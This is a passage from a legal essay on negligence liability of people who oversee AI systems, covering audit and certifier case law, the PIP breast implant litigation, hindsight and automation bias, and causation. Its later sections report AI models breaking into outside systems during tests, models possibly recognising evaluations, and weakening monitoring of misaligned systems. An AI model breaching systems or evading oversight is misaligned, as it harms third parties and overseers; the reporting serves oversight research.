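The standard of care matters only if the overseer owed the injured person a duty, and skill alone does not create one. A radiologist who happens to notice a suspicious shadow on a stranger's scan on a colleague's screen generally has no common-law duty to speak up, because she has taken on no task for that patient. The red-teamer and the auditor in the hospital example did take on a task, but for the developer, so the patient must show that this work also gave them a duty to patients. Courts have accepted this argument much more readily for bodily injuries than for financial losses.

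### Money lost by trusting an audit

In February 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven & Co certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Co, a New York rubber importer. They supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. The balance sheet put Stern's net worth at more than $1 million, but Stern was insolvent and its books contained over $700,000 of fictitious sales. Ultramares, a finance company, lent Stern money relying on the certificate and lost it when Stern collapsed the following January.

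In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court accepted that a jury could find the audit negligent but rejected Ultramares's negligence claim. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He let Ultramares pursue a fraud claim. Nine years earlier, in *Glanzer v. Shepard*, he had let a buyer of beans sue the weighers the seller had hired. The weighers knew who the buyer was and sent it a copy of their certificate, knowing it would pay by the certified weight.

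The House of Lords reached a similar result in *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical goods company, and then took it over. Caparo alleged that the audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million when Fidelity had lost over £400,000. The judges held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty as an investor, even though it already owned some shares when it bought the rest. Parliament requires audits so that shareholders can jointly supervise the directors, but Caparo had used the accounts to choose an investment. For new kinds of case, the judges looked for foreseeable harm, a sufficiently close relationship ("proximity") and a result that was fair, just and reasonable. The UK Supreme Court has since told judges to start from comparable past cases instead of applying these three requirements every time.

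Under these decisions, a claim against an AI auditor for lost money depends mainly on whether the auditor knew who would rely on its report and for what purpose. The auditor's expertise makes little difference. A bank that received the report directly before lending to an AI start-up might have a claim, but an investor who found the certificate online probably would not. Someone rejected by a hiring program that an auditor had certified as fair has an even weaker claim, since she may never have heard of the certificate.

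### Inspections that fail to prevent an injury

An inspector can owe a duty to an injured person who did not rely on the inspection. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), an inspector had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly, and a passenger was injured when it crashed. The English Court of Appeal held that the inspector and the association behind the inspection scheme owed the passenger a duty of care. The aircraft could not lawfully fly without the certificate, and the inspection existed largely to protect people like him. A patient suing an AI certifier could make the same two arguments.

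Physical damage is not always enough to establish a duty, though. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor let a cracked ship continue its voyage and it sank. The House of Lords held that his organisation, a non-profit that classified ships, owed no duty to the owners of the lost cargo. Those owners had contractual claims against the shipowner, and most had insurance. Patients have less protection of this kind, and courts give more weight to bodily injury than to lost cargo.

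American courts often turn to section 324A of the second Restatement of Torts. It covers anyone who undertakes, for payment or for free, to provide a service to another that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third person or that person's property. If they do it carelessly and physical harm results, they can be liable to the third person on any one of three grounds:

- their carelessness increased the risk of the harm;
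- they had undertaken to perform a duty that their client owed to the third person;
- the harm happened because the client or the third person relied on their undertaking.

Courts have applied this rule to both unpaid inspectors and product testers. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), an Illinois court held an insurer liable to workers hurt in the fall of a building-site hoist it had inspected for free. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court allowed a claim over an exploding extinguisher to proceed against Underwriters' Laboratories, which had tested and approved the design.

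### Whether section 324A would reach a red-teamer

A red-teamer paid by a developer to find dangerous failures in a medical program has clearly undertaken a service, and she should recognise that it protects patients. A volunteer who accepts the developer's invitation to do the same work has probably undertaken it too. Someone who probes a chatbot for fun and publishes what she finds probably has not, because she never promised anyone a thorough search. Bug bounties are harder to classify because the company pays for each flaw reported, but participants can usually stop looking whenever they like.

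Lawyers would then argue about what the red-teamer undertook to do. In the hospital example, she never tried the old scanner. If her contract listed the images to use, she could say she did everything she agreed to. If it required her to find the conditions in which the program misses tumours, leaving out a common scanner looks careless. A novice given a script has undertaken only to follow it, but developers are more likely to let an expert choose her own tests, so expertise can widen the duty indirectly.

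She would probably dispute all three grounds as well.

To decide whether a service increased the risk of harm, American courts often compare the danger with what it would have been without the service. In *Patentas v. United States* (1982), a case about Coast Guard safety checks on a tanker that exploded, a federal appeals court held that failing to reduce an existing danger does not count as increasing it. On that reading, a poor red-team test does not by itself increase the risk to patients. A patient would have to show that the test added to the danger, perhaps by persuading the developer to launch earlier.

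The developer, as the red-teamer's client, owes patients a duty of reasonable care in testing its product. The red-teamer would argue that she added to the developer's own testing and never took over the developer's duty. This argument is strong if the developer had a large testing team and weak if she was the only person who tested the program on poor images.

*Reliance* is probably the patient's best ground. An email cancelling the developer's own scanner tests because "the red team has covered image quality" would be strong evidence of it. If the hospital relied on the red-team report and the developer did not, the wording of the rule matters. Section 324A mentions reliance only by the client or the injured person, whereas its successor, section 43 of the third Restatement, also counts reliance by others.

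Even if she owes a duty, section 324A covers only physical harm, so it would not help someone whom a chatbot defamed or a lending program rejected. Under the White House accord, an injured stranger would have a stronger claim against an auditor hired to monitor safety than against one hired to assess controls.

### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

European courts have spent more than a decade considering what responsibility the certifier of a French manufacturer's breast implants had to the women who received them. The manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), sold nearly a million implants filled with faulty gel between 2001 and 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. About 30,000 French women had them, and by 2018 surgeons had removed them from more than 18,000.

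PIP needed a notified body to approve its quality system before it could sell its breast implants in the EU, and it hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV first approved the system in 1997. In March 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest-risk class, TÜV also certified the design. The design file specified medical silicone from the supplier Nusil, but PIP had been filling implants with unapproved industrial silicone since October 2002. TÜV carried out 13 checks at PIP between October 1997 and January 2010 without reporting a breach. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation within weeks.

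Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned that TÜV's contract was with PIP alone, that certification was not meant to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nothing looked suspicious. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what EU law required of notified bodies.

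In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the CJEU held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use medical devices. It found that they have no general obligation to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body has "a duty to be alert", so it must take all necessary steps once evidence suggests that a device may not comply. The court left each country to decide when a patient can claim damages.

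The CJEU also reasoned that notified bodies such as TÜV should have some discretion over how they inspect, because EU law requires them to be independent and scientifically skilled. That discretion does not extend to ignoring warning signs, and TÜV's expertise left it with less excuse for inaction once it had evidence of a problem.

### Opposite results in Germany and France

DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017) reports that the German court rejected Schmitt's claim for good in June 2017. According to Langenbucher, the judges held that TÜV could rely on PIP's documents and did not have to check independently what was in the implants. But the same court later held that patients may have a claim in tort against a notified body, depending on the facts, although they have none in contract.

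A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013 and ordered it to make interim payments of €3,400 to each of 1,700 women, about €5.8 million. TÜV had already paid when the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in July 2015, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that decision in October 2018. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, it did so because the appeal judges had not asked whether PIP's accounts would have shown that the company was buying far too little Nusil gel for the implants it sold.

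In February 2021, the Aix court ruled on another group of claims and found TÜV at fault. PIP had bought no Nusil gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 gel implants that year. Its staff deleted purchases of unapproved gel from the computer system but left the Nusil figures untouched. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) concluded that comparing purchases with production would have revealed an obvious mismatch and led to unannounced inspections. Those inspections would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming.

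TÜV objected that the comparison was difficult. Its auditors would have had to pick one gel out of many raw materials, work out how much each type of implant needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It added that PIP's implants ruptured about as often as other manufacturers' until late 2009. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) still upheld the finding of fault. The auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department, and a year without any approved gel was an obvious anomaly in its records. The French subsidiary that helped with the audits was also at fault, although it was only a subcontractor.

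The German and French courts worked from different facts, though they are often said to have judged the same conduct differently. The German courts told the CJEU that TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records. The French courts had evidence from a criminal investigation that auditors had checked the purchasing department. Once the French judges accepted that evidence, they could follow *Schmitt* and still find fault, because the missing gel was evidence that called for action. They did not need to decide that every notified body must search a client's accounts.

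The French judges also disagreed about when TÜV's responsibility began. In May 2021 the Paris appeal court held TÜV liable only from September 2006, which excluded several hundred of the 2,500 women in that case, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. Another May 2023 ruling, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° Z 22-11.541* (2023), rejected a September 2006 starting date because the records had already shown too little gel before then. It also overturned the Aix court's decision holding TÜV responsible for certificates going back to April 2001, before the fraud had started. By the Aix judges' own reasoning, TÜV should have noticed the problem at its November 2004 audit. The ruling sent the question of damages to the appeal court in Lyon.

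Some women have received larger awards. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports payments to 13 claimants averaging €16,555. According to TÜV Rheinland's own account, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, rulings in February and April 2023 permanently barred some other claimants, whose claims lower courts had found inadmissible, from recovering from the company. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, summarise the Cour de cassation's later rulings, in January and June 2024, as confirming that the certifier could be liable, because it should have made unannounced inspections or inspections prompted by the facts.

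### Certifiers of AI systems

The auditor in the hospital example read test results that included only a few images from the old scanner. This is weaker evidence than PIP's missing gel, because it shows only that the developer tested the program too little, not that the program was defective. Once Article 10 of the AI Act applies, test data will have to be sufficiently representative of the people and conditions for which a system is intended, so a shortage of scanner images could itself suggest a breach. If a court applied *Schmitt* to the AI Act, the auditor would have to ask for more images, and a patient in France could argue that failing to do so was a fault. The auditor would have a better defence if the developer had concealed the shortage.

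Most AI certifiers will not be notified bodies. According to Langenbucher, most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems may assess themselves. The main exception is certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, whose providers have not fully applied recognised technical standards. A consultancy that checks a hiring program needs no accreditation, so an injured person would have to show that it owed them a duty under general tort law. Victims also cannot use the EU's strict product liability rules against a certifier, because it did not make the product. In October 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would not have covered certifiers either.

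Article 31(9) of the AI Act requires notified bodies to take out appropriate liability insurance, unless their country accepts liability or is directly responsible for the assessment. The article does not specify whose claims the policy must cover. Langenbucher thinks the insurance is more likely to protect the provider, who might sue over a botched assessment, than the people the system injures. She points out that the Act gives victims no right to damages and that EU law directs them to seek compensation from the manufacturer instead.

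Article 31(9) probably creates no new liability, but the "appropriate" insurance it requires should probably cover whatever liability a notified body already has, including liability to patients in France. One argument for using the insurance to protect victims is that notified bodies exist largely for the victims' benefit. In *Schmitt*, the CJEU held that an almost identical clause does not by itself give patients a claim, but the ruling does not prevent a policy from paying when national law does. An insurer could still exclude such claims, so national authorities should read the policy before they approve a notified body.

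### Strict liability for gatekeepers

In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), the American law professor Frank Partnoy proposed that gatekeepers in financial markets, such as auditors, should pay a share of the damages their clients owe for securities fraud, even if the gatekeepers were not at fault. A gatekeeper and its client could set the share in their contract, above a legal minimum, and would have to disclose it. Investors could then learn something about a client from how much its auditor was willing to risk.

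Suppose the developer of the hospital's program would owe 30 patients $200,000 each, or $6 million, if the old scanner caused missed tumours. The auditor estimates a 10% chance of this. An extra $5,000 test would reduce the chance to 6%, preventing $240,000 of expected harm.

| Auditor's share | Its bill if the failure happens | Expected saving from the test | Does the test pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
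| 5% | $300,000 | $12,000 | Yes |
| 1% | $60,000 | $2,400 | No |

An auditor with a 5% share has a financial reason to run the test, even if no court would have called the auditor careless for skipping it. The share must exceed about 2.1% to have this effect, so a minimum below that would achieve little.

Langenbucher rejects strict liability for AI gatekeepers partly because the criteria they apply are unsettled. Financial auditors know what a "going concern" is, but experts still disagree about what makes an AI system fair or explainable, and benchmarks often emerge only after the audit. This uncertainty makes claims hard to predict and insurance expensive, and nervous auditors may demand more compliance than is useful.

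Another reason is limited access. An auditor that sees only part of a system may not be the party that can prevent a failure at the lowest cost, which undermines the usual economic case for making the auditor pay. Finally, the public may assume a certificate covers far more than the auditor agreed to check. An auditor hired to test for bias could then be held responsible for every other fault in the product.

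Langenbucher would instead have gatekeepers supervised before anything goes wrong. To be accredited, they would have to be competent and independent of the client. They would publish their general testing methods and standards, along with a short certificate or score for each system, without revealing the client's secrets. Client companies would need a committee, or at least a board member, able to translate between technical auditors and directors. She admits that publishing methods could erode an auditor's commercial advantage and lock in poor standards too early. Her plan also would not compensate the patient with the missed tumour, who would still depend on the developer's or hospital's liability.

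Several of Partnoy's premises hold for AI audits. Like other critics, he doubted that reputation keeps gatekeepers honest. Langenbucher thinks the problem is worse in AI, where new firms have little reputation to lose and may attract clients by being lenient. Partnoy also stressed that gatekeepers can profit from selling approvals that the law requires, even if their opinions are worth little. This applies to notified bodies whose certificates are compulsory, but much less to voluntary audits.

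He also thought courts were bad at judging whether a gatekeeper had taken enough care. That is probably true of AI audits, which Farley and Lansang say lack universally accepted standards. Strict liability removes the question of care, but someone must still decide whether the product failed. Product liability law already has a test for whether a medical program that injures patients was defective. Langenbucher's objection is much stronger for hiring programs, because a court would have to define fairness before it could decide whether one had failed.

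Partnoy's scheme also requires gatekeepers to estimate their risks and charge for them. Few AI auditors can do so yet, because they have little claims history and often see only what the client chooses to show them. Auditors who cannot tell safe clients from dangerous ones will charge everybody an average price, and some may leave the market. Notified bodies that certify medical AI are the best candidates for a small trial of his scheme. They must already carry insurance, they can refuse to certify a program if the developer withholds the test data, and their clients need the certificate.

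## What an overseer could have detected, and how a court could tell

An overseer who owes a duty can miss a failure without being negligent, because some failures are too well hidden for anyone in her position to find. In the breast implant cases, TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department, whose records showed no purchases of approved gel for a year. The evidence of an AI failure is often harder to spot and scattered across records that no single overseer sees.

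### Four conditions for detecting a failure

A failure was *detectable* by a particular overseer if four conditions held when she did the work.

- *Access*: she could examine evidence that revealed the failure, or could have got it by asking.
- *Time*: she had long enough to examine that evidence properly alongside her other work.
- *Competence*: a person with the skill the law expects of her would have recognised what the evidence meant.
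- *Authority*: she could stop the harm herself or report the failure to someone who could.

An overseer without authority can notice a failure but cannot prevent it, though people sometimes blame her anyway. Expertise directly gives an overseer only competence. It may also save her time, since experts often work faster, but it does not give her access to documents that a developer has withheld.

In the hospital example, the radiologist had the scan, the training and the power to ignore the program, but she may not have had enough time. If she read 90 scans in an eight-hour day, she had little more than five minutes for each. The red-teamer had three weeks and plenty of skill, so a court would ask whether the developer would have given her images from the old scanner. The auditor could see that such images were scarce, but needed more tests to discover how badly the program handled them. The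 AI monitor had recorded the fall in positive findings, so the question is whether the hospital's engineers should have set a lower alert threshold.

An overseer who lacks one of the conditions is not always excused. An auditor without enough access can refuse to certify a product or describe the gap in its report, so it is careless if it signs an unqualified certificate instead. A staff radiologist has less control over her workload, but she can tell her manager that she cannot read scans safely at the required speed.

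Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, missed a failure in 2026 because its staff searched too few records. Some of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that a configuration mistake had connected to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents in July. The scan had missed transcripts from another set of tests with internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering records for an outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing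 else as serious.

No reader of the first set, however skilled, could have found an incident outside it. Anthropic had relied on an automated search partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. A court would have to judge whether that choice was reasonable in July, before anyone knew there was a fourth incident.

Some errors may be beyond any human reviewer. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, points out that hospitals may buy a program precisely because it detects patterns that people cannot see. A doctor asked to verify those patterns would need abilities she does not have, so the burden of precaution in the Hand formula "effectively approaches infinity". That argument would not help the radiologist in the example, because the tumour was visible on the original scan. But the doctor who saw it there already knew the diagnosis.

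### Why missed failures look obvious afterwards

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how this *hindsight bias* affects judgments of negligence. Participants read about a city that could pay for a bridge operator during the winter to guard against flooding. One group decided in advance whether the city should pay. Another group learned that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and decided whether the city had been negligent. Both groups had the same background evidence and the same test, under which the precaution was worthwhile if the chance of a flood was above 10%.

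Only 24% of the first group wanted the precaution, but 57% of the second group found the city negligent for not taking it. A warning about hindsight made no significant difference. The participants didn't deliberate as a jury would or hear opposing experts argue, so the gap could be smaller in a real trial. Still, the second group would often have held a defendant liable for the choice that most of the first group recommended.

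Muhm and colleagues (1983) reviewed the earlier chest X-rays of patients whose cancers had been found by a Mayo Clinic lung cancer screening programme. Of 50 cancers in the outer part of the lung, 45 were visible on an earlier X-ray once the reviewers knew where to look. If "visible in retrospect" meant "negligently missed", the programme's specialists would have been negligent in 90% of these cases.

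An overseer can also miss something plainly visible because she is looking for something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) added a picture of a gorilla to a chest CT scan and asked 24 radiologists to search the scan for lung nodules. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it, and eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. A reviewer checking a chatbot's answers for offensive language could similarly read past a dangerous drug dose. A log showing that the answer was on her screen for a minute would prove that she had the chance to see the dose, but not that she was careless.

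Htin thinks hindsight is especially harmful in AI cases. After a bridge collapses, engineers can find the sheared bolt and work out what a competent inspector should have noticed. When a neural network fails, even its developers may be unable to explain why, so a court has little but the bad outcome from which to infer carelessness. This argument applies more strongly to the people who built the system than to someone who checked its outputs, because a radiologist can see a tumour without knowing why the program missed it.

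An expert witness who knows that a scan is the subject of a lawsuit is in a very different position from the radiologist who first read it. A court could reduce this hindsight by asking for a blind reading, in which several comparable radiologists who don't know about the lawsuit read the scan under the defendant's conditions. If nine out of ten found the tumour, the defendant would need a good explanation for missing it, but if only three did, her miss would look ordinary. The scan should be mixed in with many normal ones, because people overlook rare things more often. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers who searched cluttered images for a target object missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

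### Whether expertise protects against automation bias

The blind readers need to see the program's output because a wrong answer on the screen changes what people find. Experience gives some protection. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

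More recent work on brain scans also found a partial advantage for experienced readers. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists each read 20 examinations with and without an AI program, at least four weeks apart. In half of the examinations, the program marked at least one aneurysm that did not exist. These false alarms made the readers more suspicious overall, and the inexperienced ones also recommended more intensive follow-up. Even the very experienced readers sped up with the program, from an average of 154 seconds per examination to 118. Nine readers are too few to estimate how much each extra year of experience helps.

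Specialists make fewer errors when they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 7% of cases, the experts abandoned an initially correct estimate after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger. The 7% isn't directly comparable with the mammogram figures because the tasks and the definition of an error differ.

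Knowing about AI is a separate kind of expertise, and it seems to help less than one might hope. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the doctors who got error-free advice. Because all the doctors were trained, the trial can't show how untrained doctors would have done, but 20 hours of training clearly didn't stop the planted errors from lowering scores.

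Evidence from other kinds of work is mostly about the general public. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI tended to distrust its advice, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In the first of their three experiments, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than for people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People who scored higher on fluid intelligence followed the wrong answers less often.

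Working conditions also affect whether overseers catch errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An employer that makes reviewers write a long report about every suspected failure may therefore get fewer reports. Even experienced overseers can have lapses of attention. Htin cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which a faulty autothrottle left the engines producing unequal thrust. The pilots had grown used to a reliable system and failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes.

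The experiments support expecting more of experts, though far less than their unaided performance would suggest. A court that learned only that a radiologist grades 82% of mammograms correctly with good advice would badly misjudge how she performs with bad advice. An experienced overseer who knows about automation bias can reasonably take precautions, such as reading the scan before she looks at the program's marks. Htin recommends building such precautions into the system, for instance by making judges record their reasons before they see a computer's risk score. In the hospital example, the scan and the program's output appeared side by side. If the hospital chose that layout and gave the radiologist no way to hide the marks, it shares the fault for her error.

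### How strongly a miss suggests carelessness

An overseer's expertise affects what a court can infer from a missed failure. Suppose one overseer in ten is careless on a given check, and careless overseers miss 70% of failures whether or not they are experts. Careful experts miss 10%, and careful generalists miss 40%. If 1,000 experts and 1,000 generalists each check an output that contains a failure, the misses divide as follows.

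| | Misses by careless overseers | Misses by careful overseers | Chance that an overseer who missed was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 70 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 70 ÷ 160, about 44% |
| Generalists | 70 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 70 ÷ 430, about 16% |

This is Bayes' rule. With *c* for the share of careless overseers, *m* for the rate at which they miss failures and *e* for the rate at which careful overseers miss them, the chance of carelessness after a miss is

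*cm* ÷ (*cm* + (1 − *c*)*e*).

Missing a failure is much stronger evidence of carelessness in an expert than in a generalist, because careful experts rarely miss one. It justifies a closer look at how the expert worked. But most experts who missed the failure had been careful, so a court that held them all liable would penalise 90 careful people along with the 70 careless ones.

In most civil cases the claimant must show that negligence was more likely than not. English and American courts can sometimes infer negligence from the accident alone, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), if such accidents don't ordinarily happen without it. A 44% probability of negligence is too low for that inference. It would succeed if more than one expert in eight were careless, but for generalists the share would have to exceed about 36%. In either case, a real court would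 want evidence about this particular overseer, such as how long she had the scan open.

The result also depends heavily on how hard the failure was to find. If careful experts would miss this kind of tumour half the time, the chance that the radiologist was careless drops from 44% to about 13%. If they would miss it only 2% of the time, the chance rises to about 80%. Jurors who, with hindsight, look at a circled tumour and conclude that only 2% of careful experts would have missed it will be fairly sure she was careless, even if the true figure is 10% and she was probably careful.

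A second miss by the same expert would raise the chance to about 84% if the two misses were independent. If both patients had gone through the same old scanner, the misses probably weren't independent. The second miss might then be further evidence against the scanner and the program, and add little to the case against her.

### What evaluators of frontier AI can detect

Anyone applying these figures to an evaluator of frontier AI would have to guess how often a careful evaluator misses a dangerous flaw, because nobody has a reliable list of the flaws that evaluators should have found. Evaluators also have much worse access to what they examine than radiologists in a hospital do.

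Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which would at least make an auditor's access explicit. They recommend the lowest level for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor at the second level would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole organisation. If an auditor had promised only the lowest level and the company gave it convincingly forged test results, the auditor would usually not have undertaken to detect the forgery.

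Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. An auditor that approved a system should not be responsible for a fault introduced by a later update, unless it had agreed to keep monitoring.

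Evaluators can also protect readers, and themselves, by stating what their methods could miss. METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI, did this in October 2026 in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers had not intended. They worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's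 monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

If one of those models later caused serious harm through a hidden aim, METR would in a sense have missed it. But it would be hard to call the miss negligent, because METR had told readers that the evidence could not rule out a hidden aim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

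METR had far more access for another assessment, published in November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The extra access did not remove the uncertainty, because much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A court could probably order the company to disclose the redacted material in confidence, but other experts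 could not use the public version to check METR's judgement.

A court would also struggle to say what a competent evaluator does. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. In an English court, that uncertainty would probably help an evaluator who relied on the *Bolam* test.

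Experienced researchers often disagree about safety work, even when they have read the same documents. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's an estimated 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for revised preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. To build their benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimated that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answer on these pairs 77% of the time.

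The highest-scoring AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the benchmark's answer 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 had used little computation and no web search. More time might well improve both scores.

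Judging which proposal is more promising is different from finding a fault in a finished system, so the 53% isn't an error rate for auditors. But it suggests that a claimant would struggle to prove that any competent expert would have objected to a safety plan on a quick reading. It also makes AI monitors a doubtful replacement for expert judgement on questions without a checkable answer. Oversight may get harder, since *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening.

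### Whether a report would have prevented the harm

A careless overseer owes no damages in negligence if careful work would have made no difference to the outcome. For the radiologist, whether it would have made a difference is mostly a medical question, because her report goes to the doctors who would treat the patient. A report from the red-teamer would have helped only if the developer acted on it. The developer's handling of earlier warnings and its internal messages about the launch date would be good evidence of whether it would have done so.

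The red-teamer might argue that the developer would have ignored her warning. English courts resist this defence if the person ignoring the warning would also have been negligent. In *Wright v Cambridge Medical Group* (2011), a family doctor was two days late in sending a baby with a serious infection to hospital, where she received poor treatment. The Court of Appeal did not let the doctor escape liability by arguing that the hospital would have treated the baby just as badly two days earlier. By analogy, the red-teamer could not rely on the developer's carelessness. She would have a better argument if the developer could reasonably have left the fault unfixed, perhaps because it had already told hospitals not to use the program with old scanners.

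Claimants in late-diagnosis cases often struggle to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, as the law requires. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly assumed that a lump under a man's arm was harmless, delaying his cancer treatment by nine months. His chance of surviving ten years without the disease fell from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two, because even prompt treatment would probably not have cured him. If his chance had started at 60%, he could have recovered full damages for losing the cure that prompt treatment would probably have given him.

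Some courts compensate the lost chance itself. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), Washington's Supreme Court let a claim proceed after a late diagnosis of lung cancer reduced a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. Massachusetts accepted lost-chance claims for medical malpractice in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008) and set damages by multiplying the full loss by the reduction in the chance of survival. Under that rule, a drop from 39% to 25% would entitle the family to 14% of the full amount. Other American states reject such claims, while French courts regularly award a percentage for a lost chance.

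English judges do compensate lost chances in some financial cases. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), solicitors failed to warn a client about a risk in a business deal, and the Court of Appeal held that the client could recover for the lost chance that the other side would have agreed to better terms. A lender with a valid claim against an AI auditor might therefore recover for a lost chance where an injured patient could not. This is the opposite of how courts decide who is owed a duty of care, where they favour people with bodily injuries.

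Expertise can make causation easier to prove. Suppose a careless overseer failed to examine an AI system's output, and the injured person lost $200,000. A careful expert would have had a 90% chance of finding the failure, and a careful generalist 60%. In both cases, there was an 80% chance that someone would have acted on a report and a 70% chance that acting would have prevented the injury. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 50.4% chance that a careful expert's review would have prevented the injury, compared with 33.6% for a careful generalist's.

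| How the court treats causation | Careless expert pays | Careless generalist pays |
|---|---|---|
| Decides whether each step was more likely than not | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Decides whether all three steps together were more likely than not | $200,000 | Nothing |
| Compensates the lost chance | About $101,000 | About $67,000 |

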